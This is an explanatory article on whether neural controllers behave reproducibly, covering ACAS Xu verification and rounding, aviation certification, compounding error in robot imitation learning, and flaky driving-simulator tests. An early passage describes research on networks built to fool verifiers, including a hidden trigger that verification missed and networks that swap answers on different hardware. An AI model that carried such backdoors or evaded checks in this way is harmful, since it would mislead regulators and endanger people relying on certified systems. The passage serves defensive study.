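In 82 of the 320 cases, the running program violated the verifier's guarantee. With the same weights, whether the guarantee held depended on which routine the library used. The Winograd routine failed in half of its cases, and matrix multiplication on the graphics card failed in an eighth.

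Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so these are not failure rates for ordinary images. CROWN, a looser verifier that can return "cannot tell", verified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the 32 edge cases. The slack in CROWN's estimates protected it in these cases, but not against a network whose weights Jia and Rinard had chosen to cause errors.

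Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, studied that more hostile situation, in which whoever submits a network for approval has designed it to deceive. Their network contains a sum whose result depends heavily on the order of addition. The verifier and the running program add in different orders, so the network always gives the same answer in the verifier's analysis but can give either of two answers when it runs. They tested 8,500 settings of this network on MIPVerify with three solvers, and all three wrongly reported every time that no counterexample existed. They could also add the fault to an ordinary digit classifier as a hidden trigger that verification missed. A very small random change to the weights defeats this trick, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

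A verifier can round its lower limits down and its upper limits up so that its own rounding errors can't produce a false proof. The proof still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic. A hostile designer can build a network whose behavior depends on the precision or order of addition used by the machine it runs on, so that it follows its exact model in two environments and swaps its answers in a third. This verifier would pass such a network, and so would a test laboratory whose computer differed from the aircraft's.

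A claim that a network is "verified" is incomplete unless it comes with a description of the program that will run, though none of this suggests that the ACAS Xu networks contain anything hidden. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. They also describe a way to remove the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic. If all weights and intermediate values are multiples of fixed steps, the exact result of a sum is also a multiple of some step. As long as the rounding error is less than half that step, the program can round to the nearest multiple and recover the exact result on any hardware. This makes the network coarser, and methods for training such networks to be robust were much less developed.

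### Would it matter in flight?

There seem to be no published measurements of how often rounding alone changes an ACAS Xu advisory, but it can be roughly estimated. The networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 1/256 apart near 60,000, so at a distance of 60,000 feet the spacing is about a millimetre. Suppose that rounding inside the network makes the advisory uncertain in a strip a tenth of a foot wide, about 25 times that spacing, along the boundary between two advisories. If an aircraft is closing at 1,000 feet per second and the system makes one decision per second, the chance that a decision falls inside the strip is about 1 in 10,000 for each boundary crossed. A one-metre error in the measured distance is more than 30 times the width of the strip, so sensor error should change advisories far more often than rounding does.

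The strip is wider where two scores stay close over a large area. Julian and colleagues say that the best and second-best advisories are close in many parts of the table. However, their training method penalized the network more for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others, which pushed the scores apart. They found that this made the networks harder to tune, but it should also make them less sensitive to rounding.

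When a last-digit difference does change an advisory, later decisions often make it harmless. If a weak turn starts a second late, the aircraft's heading is 1.5 degrees behind, and the network can call for a stronger turn when it needs one. But ACAS Xu also uses its previous advisory to choose the next, and Katz and colleagues found that the networks have a strong bias towards repeating it. In a head-on encounter where weak left and weak right are almost tied, a last-digit difference could settle the direction, and the bias would then keep the aircraft turning that way. After 20 seconds, two otherwise identical flights would have headings 60 degrees apart, though both might be safe.

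The feedback can also make advisories alternate. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) includes second-by-second traces of simulated encounters. In one, the advisory switches from weak right to strong right and back twice over successive seconds, because the network for "previously weak" outputs a strong turn there and the network for "previously strong" outputs a weak one. Rounding does not cause this alternation, but an aircraft that stays near a boundary between advisories gives rounding several chances to change the advisory instead of one.

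Another trace shows where tiny differences could matter much more. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends of that range mean straight behind. As the angle jumped from one end to the other, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, a few seconds before a near collision. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the switch. With an intruder almost exactly behind, the last digit of the calculated angle could determine whether the network receives a value near −180 or near 180. The angle also jumps in the three other traces they print in full, but there the advisory stays the same.

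### Proofs that include the motion

A proof that aircraft will not collide has to model how they move. Bak and Tran started from every possible near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they identified the positions from which the networks would have issued the advisory that led there. If they could trace a path back to a point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, they had found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near collision.

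The researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks, which kept the number of cases finite. They could then run the networks on each grid point without analyzing the networks' internal workings. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

The full proof still failed. The search had 1,267,200 groups of collision states to check, and it usually found a dangerous encounter in under a minute. The original networks, without the grid, also failed in these encounters. In one case, the aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path and the advisories turned it back into that path.

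| Own aircraft's speed | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 ft/s | Near collisions found, also without the grid |
| 950 to 1,000 ft/s | Near collision found at 964.1 ft/s, also without the grid |
| 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | Proved safe with the grid, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes |
| 200 ft/s, intruder at 185 ft/s | Proved safe with the grid, in about a minute |

An earlier proof, in Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), used the speeds in the last row. It covered simplified open-source networks inspired by ACAS Xu and took 227 hours of processor time. A "safe" result at one pair of speeds is evidently little evidence of safety at the others.

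Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters, which contained an average of 17 near collisions when both aircraft flew level and 0.07 when their heights were converging. In 150 million converging encounters, the fastest own aircraft in any near collision was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search had found one at 964. The collision rate from such simulations may be closely reproducible, but another laboratory that reproduced it could miss the same cases.

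A last-digit rounding difference can push an aircraft's position into the neighbouring grid cell and change the advisory, but the proof covers both cells. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) achieves a similar tolerance to rounding by using a nondeterministic envelope for collision avoidance that earlier work had proved safe. The envelope is a set of permitted actions for each situation, any of which keeps the aircraft safe, so a verifier only has to check that the network's choice is in the set. If two nearly tied advisories are both permitted, rounding can select either one safely. The networks tested for vertical avoidance sometimes gave advisories outside the envelope, and one counterexample leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

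### What certification asks for

Conventional airborne software follows the DO-178C guidance document. Developers trace requirements to code and tests, run tests on the computer that will fly or a close equivalent, and review details including floating-point arithmetic and the longest time a routine can take. These checks rely on the program behaving in service as it did in testing. A trained network with fixed weights and a fixed order of addition can do this as well as any other program. However, its requirements can't be traced to individual lines of code, because nobody wrote its 599,000 numbers by hand.

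SAE and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aerospace, have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, to deal with this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a three-month consultation in November 2025 on its first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A network that steers a drone out of danger without a pilot seems to fall outside that scope. The news site Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal sets out a general framework in line with the EU's AI Act, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation chiefs in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed NPA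 2025-07 and a "proposed" third issue of its AI concept paper as the core of its approach.

The first approvals will probably go to simpler systems. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names software that warns of running off the end of a runway, followed by software that spots other aircraft. The experiments with verifiers suggest that any such approval should name the processor, the compiler, the library routines and the order of addition along with the weights, and that the proof should be rechecked if any of these changes.

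### What a regulator could replay

This system is easier to audit than a hosted language model. The network uses no random seed and no batching, and all 45 sets of weights would fit in less than 3 megabytes. For one intruder, it takes seven numbers a second as input, or 28 bytes if each number takes four. Recording a 159-second encounter, the length of Bak and Tran's longest trace, would therefore take less than 5 kilobytes. A regulator with that recording, the weights, and the same program on the same type of processor should be able to reproduce every advisory exactly.

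The complete ACAS Xu needs a somewhat longer record. To allow for sensor error, it scores several possible positions of each intruder and takes a weighted sum of the scores, so the recorder would have to keep those positions and weights too. The system may have to handle 30 intruders at once.

It would also have to keep them at full precision. In the encounter at 964.1 feet per second, the aircraft ended up 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. If an investigator reran the encounter with the starting heading rounded to a hundredth of a degree, the rounding error of up to 0.005 degrees would move the aircraft sideways by up to about six feet over 75 seconds. That could turn the near collision into a miss even if every advisory stayed the same. Bak and Tran evidently saw this problem, because they round the values in their tables but give the starting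 states separately to as many as 16 digits.

A regulator can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but has no similarly quick way to check a proof that none exists. In Zombori and colleagues' experiment, the solvers wrongly reported that no counterexample existed. Katz and colleagues' list of future work includes proofs that an independent program could check.

An investigator who replays the advisories still has to simulate the wind, the aircraft's response and what the other pilot would have done to find out whether another advisory would have avoided a collision, because the recorder has no data for a flight that never took place. The recorder could at least store all five scores each second, which would take 20 bytes, instead of only the winning advisory. The investigator would then see whether that advisory had won clearly or only by a last digit, in which case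 a different processor might have produced another advisory.

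## Factory robots trained on demonstrations: how small errors grow

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories, so a last-digit difference has no effect unless two of them are nearly tied. A robot arm's commands, such as joint angles or hand positions, can take any value in a range, so a tiny change in the camera image nearly always changes the movement a little. The steps that follow determine whether that change becomes noticeable.

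Such robots are now on trial in car factories. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot built by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Vision-language-action models usually learn much of their skill by imitating people.

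### Copying an expert

The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*. A person steers the robot through the task many times while software records the state of the robot and its surroundings at each step, along with the action the person chose. Engineers then train a network, called a policy, to predict the action from the state, much as they would train a network to label photographs.

Training measures how far the network's actions differ from the expert's in states that the expert reached. Once the network controls the robot, its own actions determine which states come next. For example, the hand might close three millimetres too far to the left, leaving the bracket hanging at an angle. The expert rarely let a bracket hang like that, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do, and the network has to extrapolate. If it does this badly, the bracket tilts further and the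 next state is even less like the recordings. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

### The arithmetic of growth

Take two runs of the same robot and let e_t be the gap between them at step t. In the simplest model, every step multiplies the gap by the same number a:

`e_(t+1) = a × e_t, so e_t = a^t × e_0`

Suppose the runs start 10⁻⁷ metres apart, about the size of the rounding error in a 32-bit number near 1, and the robot acts ten times a second. With a = 1.1, the gap grows to 0.1 metres after about 145 steps, or 14.5 seconds. With a = 0.9, it shrinks in the same time to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, far less than the width of an atom.

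The *Lyapunov exponent* expresses this growth as a rate. For a very small starting gap, it is the long-run average of the logarithm of the growth per step:

`λ = (1/t) × ln(e_t / e_0), as t becomes very large`

Here the exponent λ is ln a, or about 0.095 per step for a = 1.1 and −0.105 for a = 0.9. Neighbouring runs separate when λ is positive and converge when it is negative. The exponent depends on the whole closed loop of robot, surroundings and policy, so the same arm can have a negative exponent under one policy and a positive one under another.

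If λ is positive, a gap needs ln(D / e_0) / λ steps to reach a size D. For a = 1.1 and D = 10 centimetres, this gives:

| Source of the starting gap | Size in metres | Time to reach 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in double precision | 10⁻¹⁶ | 36 seconds |
| Rounding in 32-bit precision | 10⁻⁷ | 14.5 seconds |
| A bracket lying a millimetre off | 10⁻³ | 5 seconds |

Nine more digits of precision delay the divergence by only 22 seconds. Batch-invariant arithmetic, which made the language model server's answers identical, could remove the rounding difference, but not the difference due to the bracket. A bitwise difference matters physically if the exponent is positive, the task lasts long enough for the gap to outgrow the tolerance, and no larger disturbance has already separated the runs. On a factory floor, a larger disturbance nearly always separates them first. In a simulator, two runs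 can start from exactly the same state, so rounding may be the only difference between them.

The formula is a simplification, because a real robot's growth factor changes as it works. Suppose the gap between two runs grows by a factor of 1.1 on each of 20 steps while the robot carries a bracket, then halves on each of 5 steps as the sloping walls of a container guide the bracket into place. The overall factor is 1.1^20 / 2^5, or about 0.2, so the runs end closer together than they began. Contact can also widen the gap suddenly. If a fingertip catches the edge of a bracket in one run and slides past it in the other, a gap of a few micrometres becomes a gap of centimetres in a single step, regardless of the earlier growth factor.

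### Why older results were reassuring

For tasks with a limited set of actions, such as moves on a chessboard, theory had suggested that compounding error was a nuisance and not much worse. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the damage grows at most with the square of the task's length. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, state the bound in a compact form. If a task has H steps and the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε at each step, then the expected loss, counted in steps, is at most of the order of:

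`min(H, ε × H²)`

The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers and loses all H − t + 1 remaining steps. Multiplying this probability by the number of steps lost and summing over all t gives the bound. For ε = 0.001, the bound is 4.9 lost steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

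Rajaraman and colleagues also showed that on some tasks, no learning algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can ask the expert for advice as it learns. But for cases where it is known how actions change the state, they give an algorithm whose loss grows only with H^1.5.

Here, ε is the probability that the policy fails to match the expert exactly. An exact match is possible for a chess move, but a policy will almost never match a joint angle to the last digit. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of samples n grows, while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. With ε = 1, the bound shows only that the policy might lose all H steps, which is trivial. Engineers could make exact matches possible by rounding the actions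 to a grid, but rounding introduces its own error, which can grow like any other.

### A stable machine that a good copy makes unstable

Simchowitz and colleagues asked how bad compounding error can get for continuous actions when everything else is favourable. They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that its actions change smoothly as the state changes, and that the recordings contain no noise. The physics is also deterministic and smooth. The learning program has n recordings but no description of the physics, and it can't experiment on the robot.

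They also assume a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. For two runs of the same machine, with some constant C and some ρ below 1:

`gap after t steps ≤ C × ρ^t × (starting gap) + sum over k of C × ρ^(t−k) × (difference in actions at step k)`

This has to hold both when the expert controls the machine (*closed loop*) and when the machine carries out a list of actions fixed in advance (*open loop*). An arm that always settles back towards its commanded position behaves roughly like this. One would expect a policy with small errors to be safe on such a machine.

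It need not be. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which an ordinary learning algorithm can achieve a training error of about ε_n, which shrinks as the number of recordings grows. Yet for any algorithm, at least one task in the family gives an error in operation of at least:

`constant × min(1.05^H × ε_n, 1 / (M × L²))`

L limits how steeply the policy's actions change with the state, and M limits how quickly that slope can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for a 100-step task and 17,000 for a 200-step task. More recordings reduce ε_n but don't change the growth factor. A second theorem shows that the probability of these errors does not shrink as n or H grows, so they aren't confined to a few rare runs.

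The result applies to "simple" policies, meaning those that are smooth, depend only on the current state and, if they use randomness, add the same kind of noise in every state. It holds however such a policy was learned, so it also applies to more elaborate methods that infer the expert's goals from the same recordings.

The proof relies on two machines that look identical in the recordings and need opposite treatment. Each has a state with two numbers, p and q, and p′ and q′ are their values one step later. With the settings that Simchowitz and colleagues used in their simulation, and no action from the policy, the machines follow these rules:

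`Machine 1: p′ = 1.125p + 0.1875q and q′ = −0.1875p + 0.75q`

`Machine 2: p′ = −0.96875p + 0.1875q and q′ = 0.75q`

Without any action from the policy, p and q both settle at zero. The policy's action adds to p′ and q′. In the recordings made near the resting point, p is always zero, and both experts add −0.1875q to p′, which keeps p at zero. If p were disturbed, the expert on Machine 1 would add −1.125p and the expert on Machine 2 would add +0.96875p, but no recording contains such a disturbance.

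A policy that copies the recordings well will therefore add −0.1875q plus some multiple of p, say a × p, where nothing in the data determines a. The q terms cancel, which leaves:

`Machine 1: p′ = (1.125 + a) × p`

`Machine 2: p′ = (−0.96875 + a) × p`

p shrinks only if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1. This requires a < −0.125 on Machine 1 and a > −0.03125 on Machine 2, so no single value works for both. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.078, multiplies the size of p by about 1.047 at every step on either machine, which is a 98-fold increase over 100 steps.

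This is odd because both machines were stable to begin with. On Machine 1, the term 0.1875q kept p from growing, and the part of the expert's action that the policy copies accurately cancels that term. A policy that did nothing would be safe here, but it would be a poor copy of the expert. Given the machine's identity, the learning program could choose a suitable a and avoid the problem.

The first small error in p comes from another part of the task. In half the runs, the robot starts in a region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the network can only approximate, so it arrives near the resting point with p slightly off zero.

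Simchowitz and colleagues then trained policies on a four-number version of Machine 1, using 8,192 recordings, and ran each policy for up to 32 steps from 80 starting points. As they trained an ordinary behaviour-cloning network for longer, its error on held-out recordings fell while its error in operation rose. An engineer who chose between versions by held-out error, the usual test, would therefore have kept the worse one. Random commands gave larger errors at first, but these stopped growing and were eventually smaller than those of any learned policy.

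The machine is artificial, and its designers built it to be hard. The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that picking up brackets is one of them. The reason for the failure does apply to real robots, because demonstrations by a skilled person contain few disturbances and therefore little information about how to correct them.

### Policies that escape the bound

The bound fails if any one of the conditions on simple policies fails. Simchowitz and colleagues explain this with a machine that has one number, x, and an unknown sign:

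`x′ = 1.1x + action, or x′ = −1.1x + action`

If the policy adds −1.1x, it removes the error at once on the first machine and multiplies it by −2.2 on the second. Adding +1.1x does the reverse. A policy could alternate between the two, or it could toss a coin at every step. Starting from an error of 1, ten steps give:

| Policy | Error after ten steps | Same result on every run? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.6 in size on either machine | Yes |
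| Always add −1.1x | 0 on one machine, about 2,700 on the other | Yes |
| Alternate between −1.1x and +1.1x | 0 on either machine | Yes |
| Toss a coin between them | 0 in 1,023 runs of 1,024, about 2,700 in the other | No |

The coin works because one of the two actions always removes the error completely, and after that it stays at zero. The average size of the error over all runs is 2.6, exactly what it would be if the policy had done nothing. The coin is still the better choice if the harm from one failure is limited, as when a dropped bracket does the same harm whether it lands one metre away or ten.

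*Diffusion policies*, which are popular in robotics, also use randomness that depends on the state. The program starts with random numbers in place of an action. A network then repeatedly removes some of the noise, taking the current camera image into account, until a plausible action is left. Different starting noise can lead to a different action in the same state. Engineers usually choose these policies because people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may steer straight at it, while a diffusion policy can pick a side. In the simulation, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary behaviour cloning even though the expert had only one way of acting.

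*Action chunking* gave a further improvement. The policy predicts several actions from one observation, and the robot carries them all out before the policy receives another. As a rough illustration, suppose that the policy's response to each new observation multiplies the error by 1.5, while each step without a new observation multiplies it by 0.9 because the machine is stable. With one action per observation, the error grows by half at every step. With chunks of four, it is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.9³, or 1.09, per chunk. With chunks of eight, the factor is 1.5 × 0.9⁷, or 0.72, so the error shrinks toward zero. However, chunking also slows the robot's reactions. At ten steps a second, a bracket that slips just after an eight-action chunk begins will go uncorrected for most of a second.

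Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee based on this observation in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the machine is stable in open loop, sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially, without changes to the recordings. They argue that many robots meet this condition because the policy only sends a desired position and a faster low-level controller pulls the arm towards it.

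No such method works if the machine is unstable in open loop. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps, up to a ceiling, under every possible policy, including random ones and ones with memory. An error of one millionth could reach the ceiling in 20 steps. The only remedy is to record different demonstrations. They show that if the expert's states are spread widely enough, plain behaviour cloning works, and its error in operation grows only in proportion to H.

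Zhang and colleagues describe a simple way to get such recordings by adding random noise to the robot's movements while the expert demonstrates. The noise knocks the robot off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. In the two-machine example, the noise would push p away from zero, and the recordings would show whether the expert adds −1.125p or +0.96875p. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more complicated methods in which an expert repeatedly corrects the partly trained policy. On a simulated humanoid, the more complicated methods sometimes did worse than noise alone.

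### Fewer failures, less repeatable runs

Randomness in a policy can therefore reduce accumulated error while making individual runs unrepeatable. Measured by correctly placed brackets, the coin-tossing policy is much better than one that always fails on half the machines. But an investigator who sees one large error and 1,023 runs without any may not see that error again in another thousand runs. Simchowitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in theory. For a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, large errors can still build up, but only in rare runs.

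Saving the seed or the starting noise helps only partly, because a second physical run never produces quite the same camera image. If the robot is close to switching between passing on the left and passing on the right, a slightly different image can make it pass on the other side.

Other remedies do not reduce repeatability. The alternating policy is deterministic, and so is a chunked policy without random noise. Noise in the demonstrations affects only training, and the trained policy can still have fixed weights and no random draws. A closed loop that corrects its errors also makes runs more alike, because it shrinks the gap between two runs just as it shrinks the gap between a run and the expert's path. It seems better to try chunking and richer recordings first, and to accept randomness where the task has several good solutions.

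### What 96% means on a production line

If the Mercedes-Benz figure of 96% applies to each bracket and the picks are independent, the chance of 20 correct picks in a row is 0.96^20, or 44%. But failures may well come in clusters. Suppose one bin in ten contains tangled brackets, and the robot fails on 40% of picks from that bin and none from the others. The overall success rate is still 96%, but about 90% of bins now yield 20 correct picks in a row. A plant could handle these clustered failures by having somebody check the bins beforehand, whereas independent failures would require a worker to step in all along the line.

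According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long each took or the pace of the line. If the 96% success rate came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 80% to 99%. If it came from 960 in 1,000, the interval is about 95% to 97%.

*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line, after a few weeks of additional training. He is in effect claiming that the success rate is statistically reproducible across settings, which would be impressive, since lighting, bins and brackets all change. Outsiders would need the counts from both settings to judge how small the drop was.

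Success also varies widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Google's robot model had success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush. Its predecessor's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%. Error growth may explain part of the spread, since a hinge guides the lid back onto its path, while each brush stroke scatters the rubbish differently and changes what the next stroke has to do.

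Repeated evaluations of one robot differ by chance alone. If the true success rate is 52% and each evaluation has 25 independent attempts, the results have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two laboratories could easily report 44% and 60% for the same robot running the same software. At a true success rate of 93%, the standard deviation is about 5 points. These figures are minimums, because they assume that both laboratories arrange the brush, the rubbish and the lighting identically. The question of how many runs are needed to compare two systems fairly also arises in driving simulators.

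### Replaying a failed pick

If the robot drops a bracket and an investigator has a complete recording, the investigator can send the recorded actions to the robot again without running the policy. If the machine is stable in open loop, small differences in the starting position fade and the arm closely repeats its original path, including any mistake the policy made. With a = 0.9, for example, a starting gap of one millimetre shrinks to about five micrometres in five seconds. This kind of replay works because of the same stability that makes chunking work.

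The replay can help separate a bad command from a mechanical problem. If the arm follows the recorded commands but ends up somewhere else, the investigator should look at the motors, the joints or the load. If it takes the same path and closes its hand two centimetres from where the bracket had been, the commands were wrong. It is much harder to establish whether a bracket would slip again, because the first pick disturbed the bin, nobody can put every bracket back where it was, and a small change in the grip can change the outcome.

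The other option is to leave the robot switched off, feed the recorded images to the policy one step at a time and compare its output with the recorded actions. Since every image comes from the recording, an error at one step can't affect the next, and the first mismatch shows where the rerun diverges from the original. This requires the same model version, the starting noise for each chunk and the point where each chunk began. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, one model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The log would therefore also have to include the messages between them for an investigator to tell a clumsy grasp from a correct grasp of the wrong bracket.

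Apart from the images, such a log is small. If a robot with 30 joints takes ten actions a second and each number is stored in four bytes, the actions take up 1,200 bytes a second. The starting noise adds no more than that if it has one number for each action value.

The investigator can also run a diffusion policy a thousand times on the image from just before the failure, with fresh noise each time. If 600 of the proposed movements miss the bracket, the policy handles that situation badly and a repair should start with the training data. If only two miss, the failure came from an unlucky noise sample, and the same policy would probably have picked up the bracket on a second attempt. Confirming that requires a simulator or a real robot with a freshly filled bin.

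## Driving simulators: the same test with different results

A driving simulator is a program that calculates how a virtual car and the traffic around it move, and draws what the car's cameras would see. The driving software under test receives these images and returns steering, throttle and brake commands, so the test runs in a closed loop. Developers can restart a test with one command, and can send a virtual pedestrian out between parked cars a thousand times without endangering anyone. But Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues note in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) that one driving scenario can easily take several minutes, while a test of ordinary software takes seconds or milliseconds.

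Engineers who debug a failure rerun the test after each attempted repair. In regression testing, they rerun old tests on every new version, and a new failure in a test that used to pass suggests a bug in the new code. Companies also use pass rates in simulation as safety evidence. *Flaky tests*, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nothing under test has changed, make all of these uses unreliable. If 10 tests in a set of 1,000 are flaky and each independently fails half the time, all ten pass together only once in 1,024 runs on average, so nearly every new version looks broken. Birchler, Rohrbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *SensoDat* that such failures delay releases without necessarily revealing a bug in the car.

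### A thousand runs at one junction

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how closely repeated runs of the same test match in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a video game engine. A game engine repeatedly reads the inputs, advances the physics by a short time step and draws a frame. Many games set each time step to the time the previous frame took to draw. This keeps the game smooth on a slow computer, but makes the physics depend on the computer's speed.

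Chance and colleagues removed that source of variation by fixing the time step at 0.05 seconds. They then staged six scenes at a T-junction, with cars and pedestrians following fixed points 10 centimetres apart. No learned driving software took part, so the variation had to come from the simulator, its simple built-in controllers or the computer. They repeated each scene 1,000 times, recorded every position each tenth of a second, and calculated:

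`σ_a(t) = standard deviation, across the runs, of the position of a at time t`

`max σ = the largest σ_a(t) for any car or pedestrian a at any time t`

They set a tolerance of 1 centimetre, because an error of a metre could turn a near miss into a collision. They also ran other programs alongside the simulator to occupy up to about 95% of the processor and graphics card.

| Scene | max σ, all data | max σ before any collision, load up to 75% |
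|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | Under 10⁻⁹ cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Under 10⁻⁹ cm | Under 10⁻⁹ cm |

Cars that hit something took widely different paths afterwards from run to run, even on a lightly loaded computer. In the scene with the struck pedestrian, the path of a second car that had no part in the collision also began to vary about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues therefore advise engineers to end a test at the first collision. That is reasonable for testing whether a car crashes, but it rules out testing what the car does next.

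Above about 75% load, cars varied too much even without a collision, probably because of scheduling. The operating system divides the processor's time among many tasks, and on a busy computer it may delay some of them or run them in a different order, which can also change the order of additions. When Chance and colleagues gave the simulator priority over other programs, the variation at 75% load fell considerably but did not disappear. Tying the simulator to a single processor core reduced variation by only 2%, and Unreal's own settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference.

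In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three deviated by about 10 centimetres. If all three deviated in the same direction, the standard deviation would be only about 0.55 centimetres, which is within the tolerance. Also reporting the largest deviation of any single run would be safer.

These results come from one computer and one version of CARLA, so Chance and colleagues propose a procedure for finding the tolerable range on any other setup. Engineers choose a tolerance and script some scenes with collisions and some without. They fix the time step, the random seeds and the software version, and check the computer's memory for faults. Then they raise the load in stages and repeat each scene many times, increasing the number of runs tenfold at a time until they trust the maximum. The tolerable range consists of the loads and events for which max σ stays below the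 tolerance.

### From centimetres to verdicts

A difference of one centimetre changes a test's result only if the car was already close to failing or if the driving software amplifies it, as a robot's policy can. Birchler and colleagues built SDC-Scissor, a tool that predicts from the shape of a road whether a test is worth running. They discarded flaky tests to avoid inaccurate results. In their simple tests, run in the BeamNG simulator, a car had to stay in its lane on an empty, flat road in sunshine.

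Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked at a wider range of tests. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for a fifth, slower one, and ran every test ten times. They fixed the random seeds and other settings wherever the simulator allowed it. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed across the ten runs.

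| Setup | Stay in lane | Avoid vehicles | Avoid fixed objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a conventional controller) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (a single network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1% | – | – | – |

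The last two rows are for the same simulator and driver, so the surroundings must account for most of the difference between 67% and 1%. Amini and colleagues conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG, but some of that gap may exist because the two built-in drivers are different programs. They also think Pylot does better than Transfuser because Pylot's conventional controller smooths out the errors its networks make when images differ slightly.

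Running each test once would have missed many failures. In BeamNG's town, running 1,000 tests once each revealed 240 lane-keeping failures, while running each test ten times revealed 669. But a Pylot test takes 5.6 minutes on average, so 10,000 runs would take about 39 days on one computer. Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a test's settings and first result whether it was flaky, and reran only the tests that the classifier flagged. This cut the Pylot runs to 3,631, although the worst cases found were somewhat milder.

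Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests to check whether they were just simulator glitches that engineers should throw away. Of these, 28 showed ordinary driving that turned out differently, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning round. Only one showed something physically impossible, when the streets vanished and left the car in mid-air.

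### Where two runs part

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested a newer version of CARLA with TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser. They used a public set of 220 short routes, each with one hazard, and drove every route ten times. On 96 routes (43.6%), the number of violations of at least one safety rule differed between runs. Their earlier study, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), found a share of just over 31%. These shares are not directly comparable with those of Amini and colleagues, because here a run with two collisions counts as different from a run with one, even though the car fails both times.

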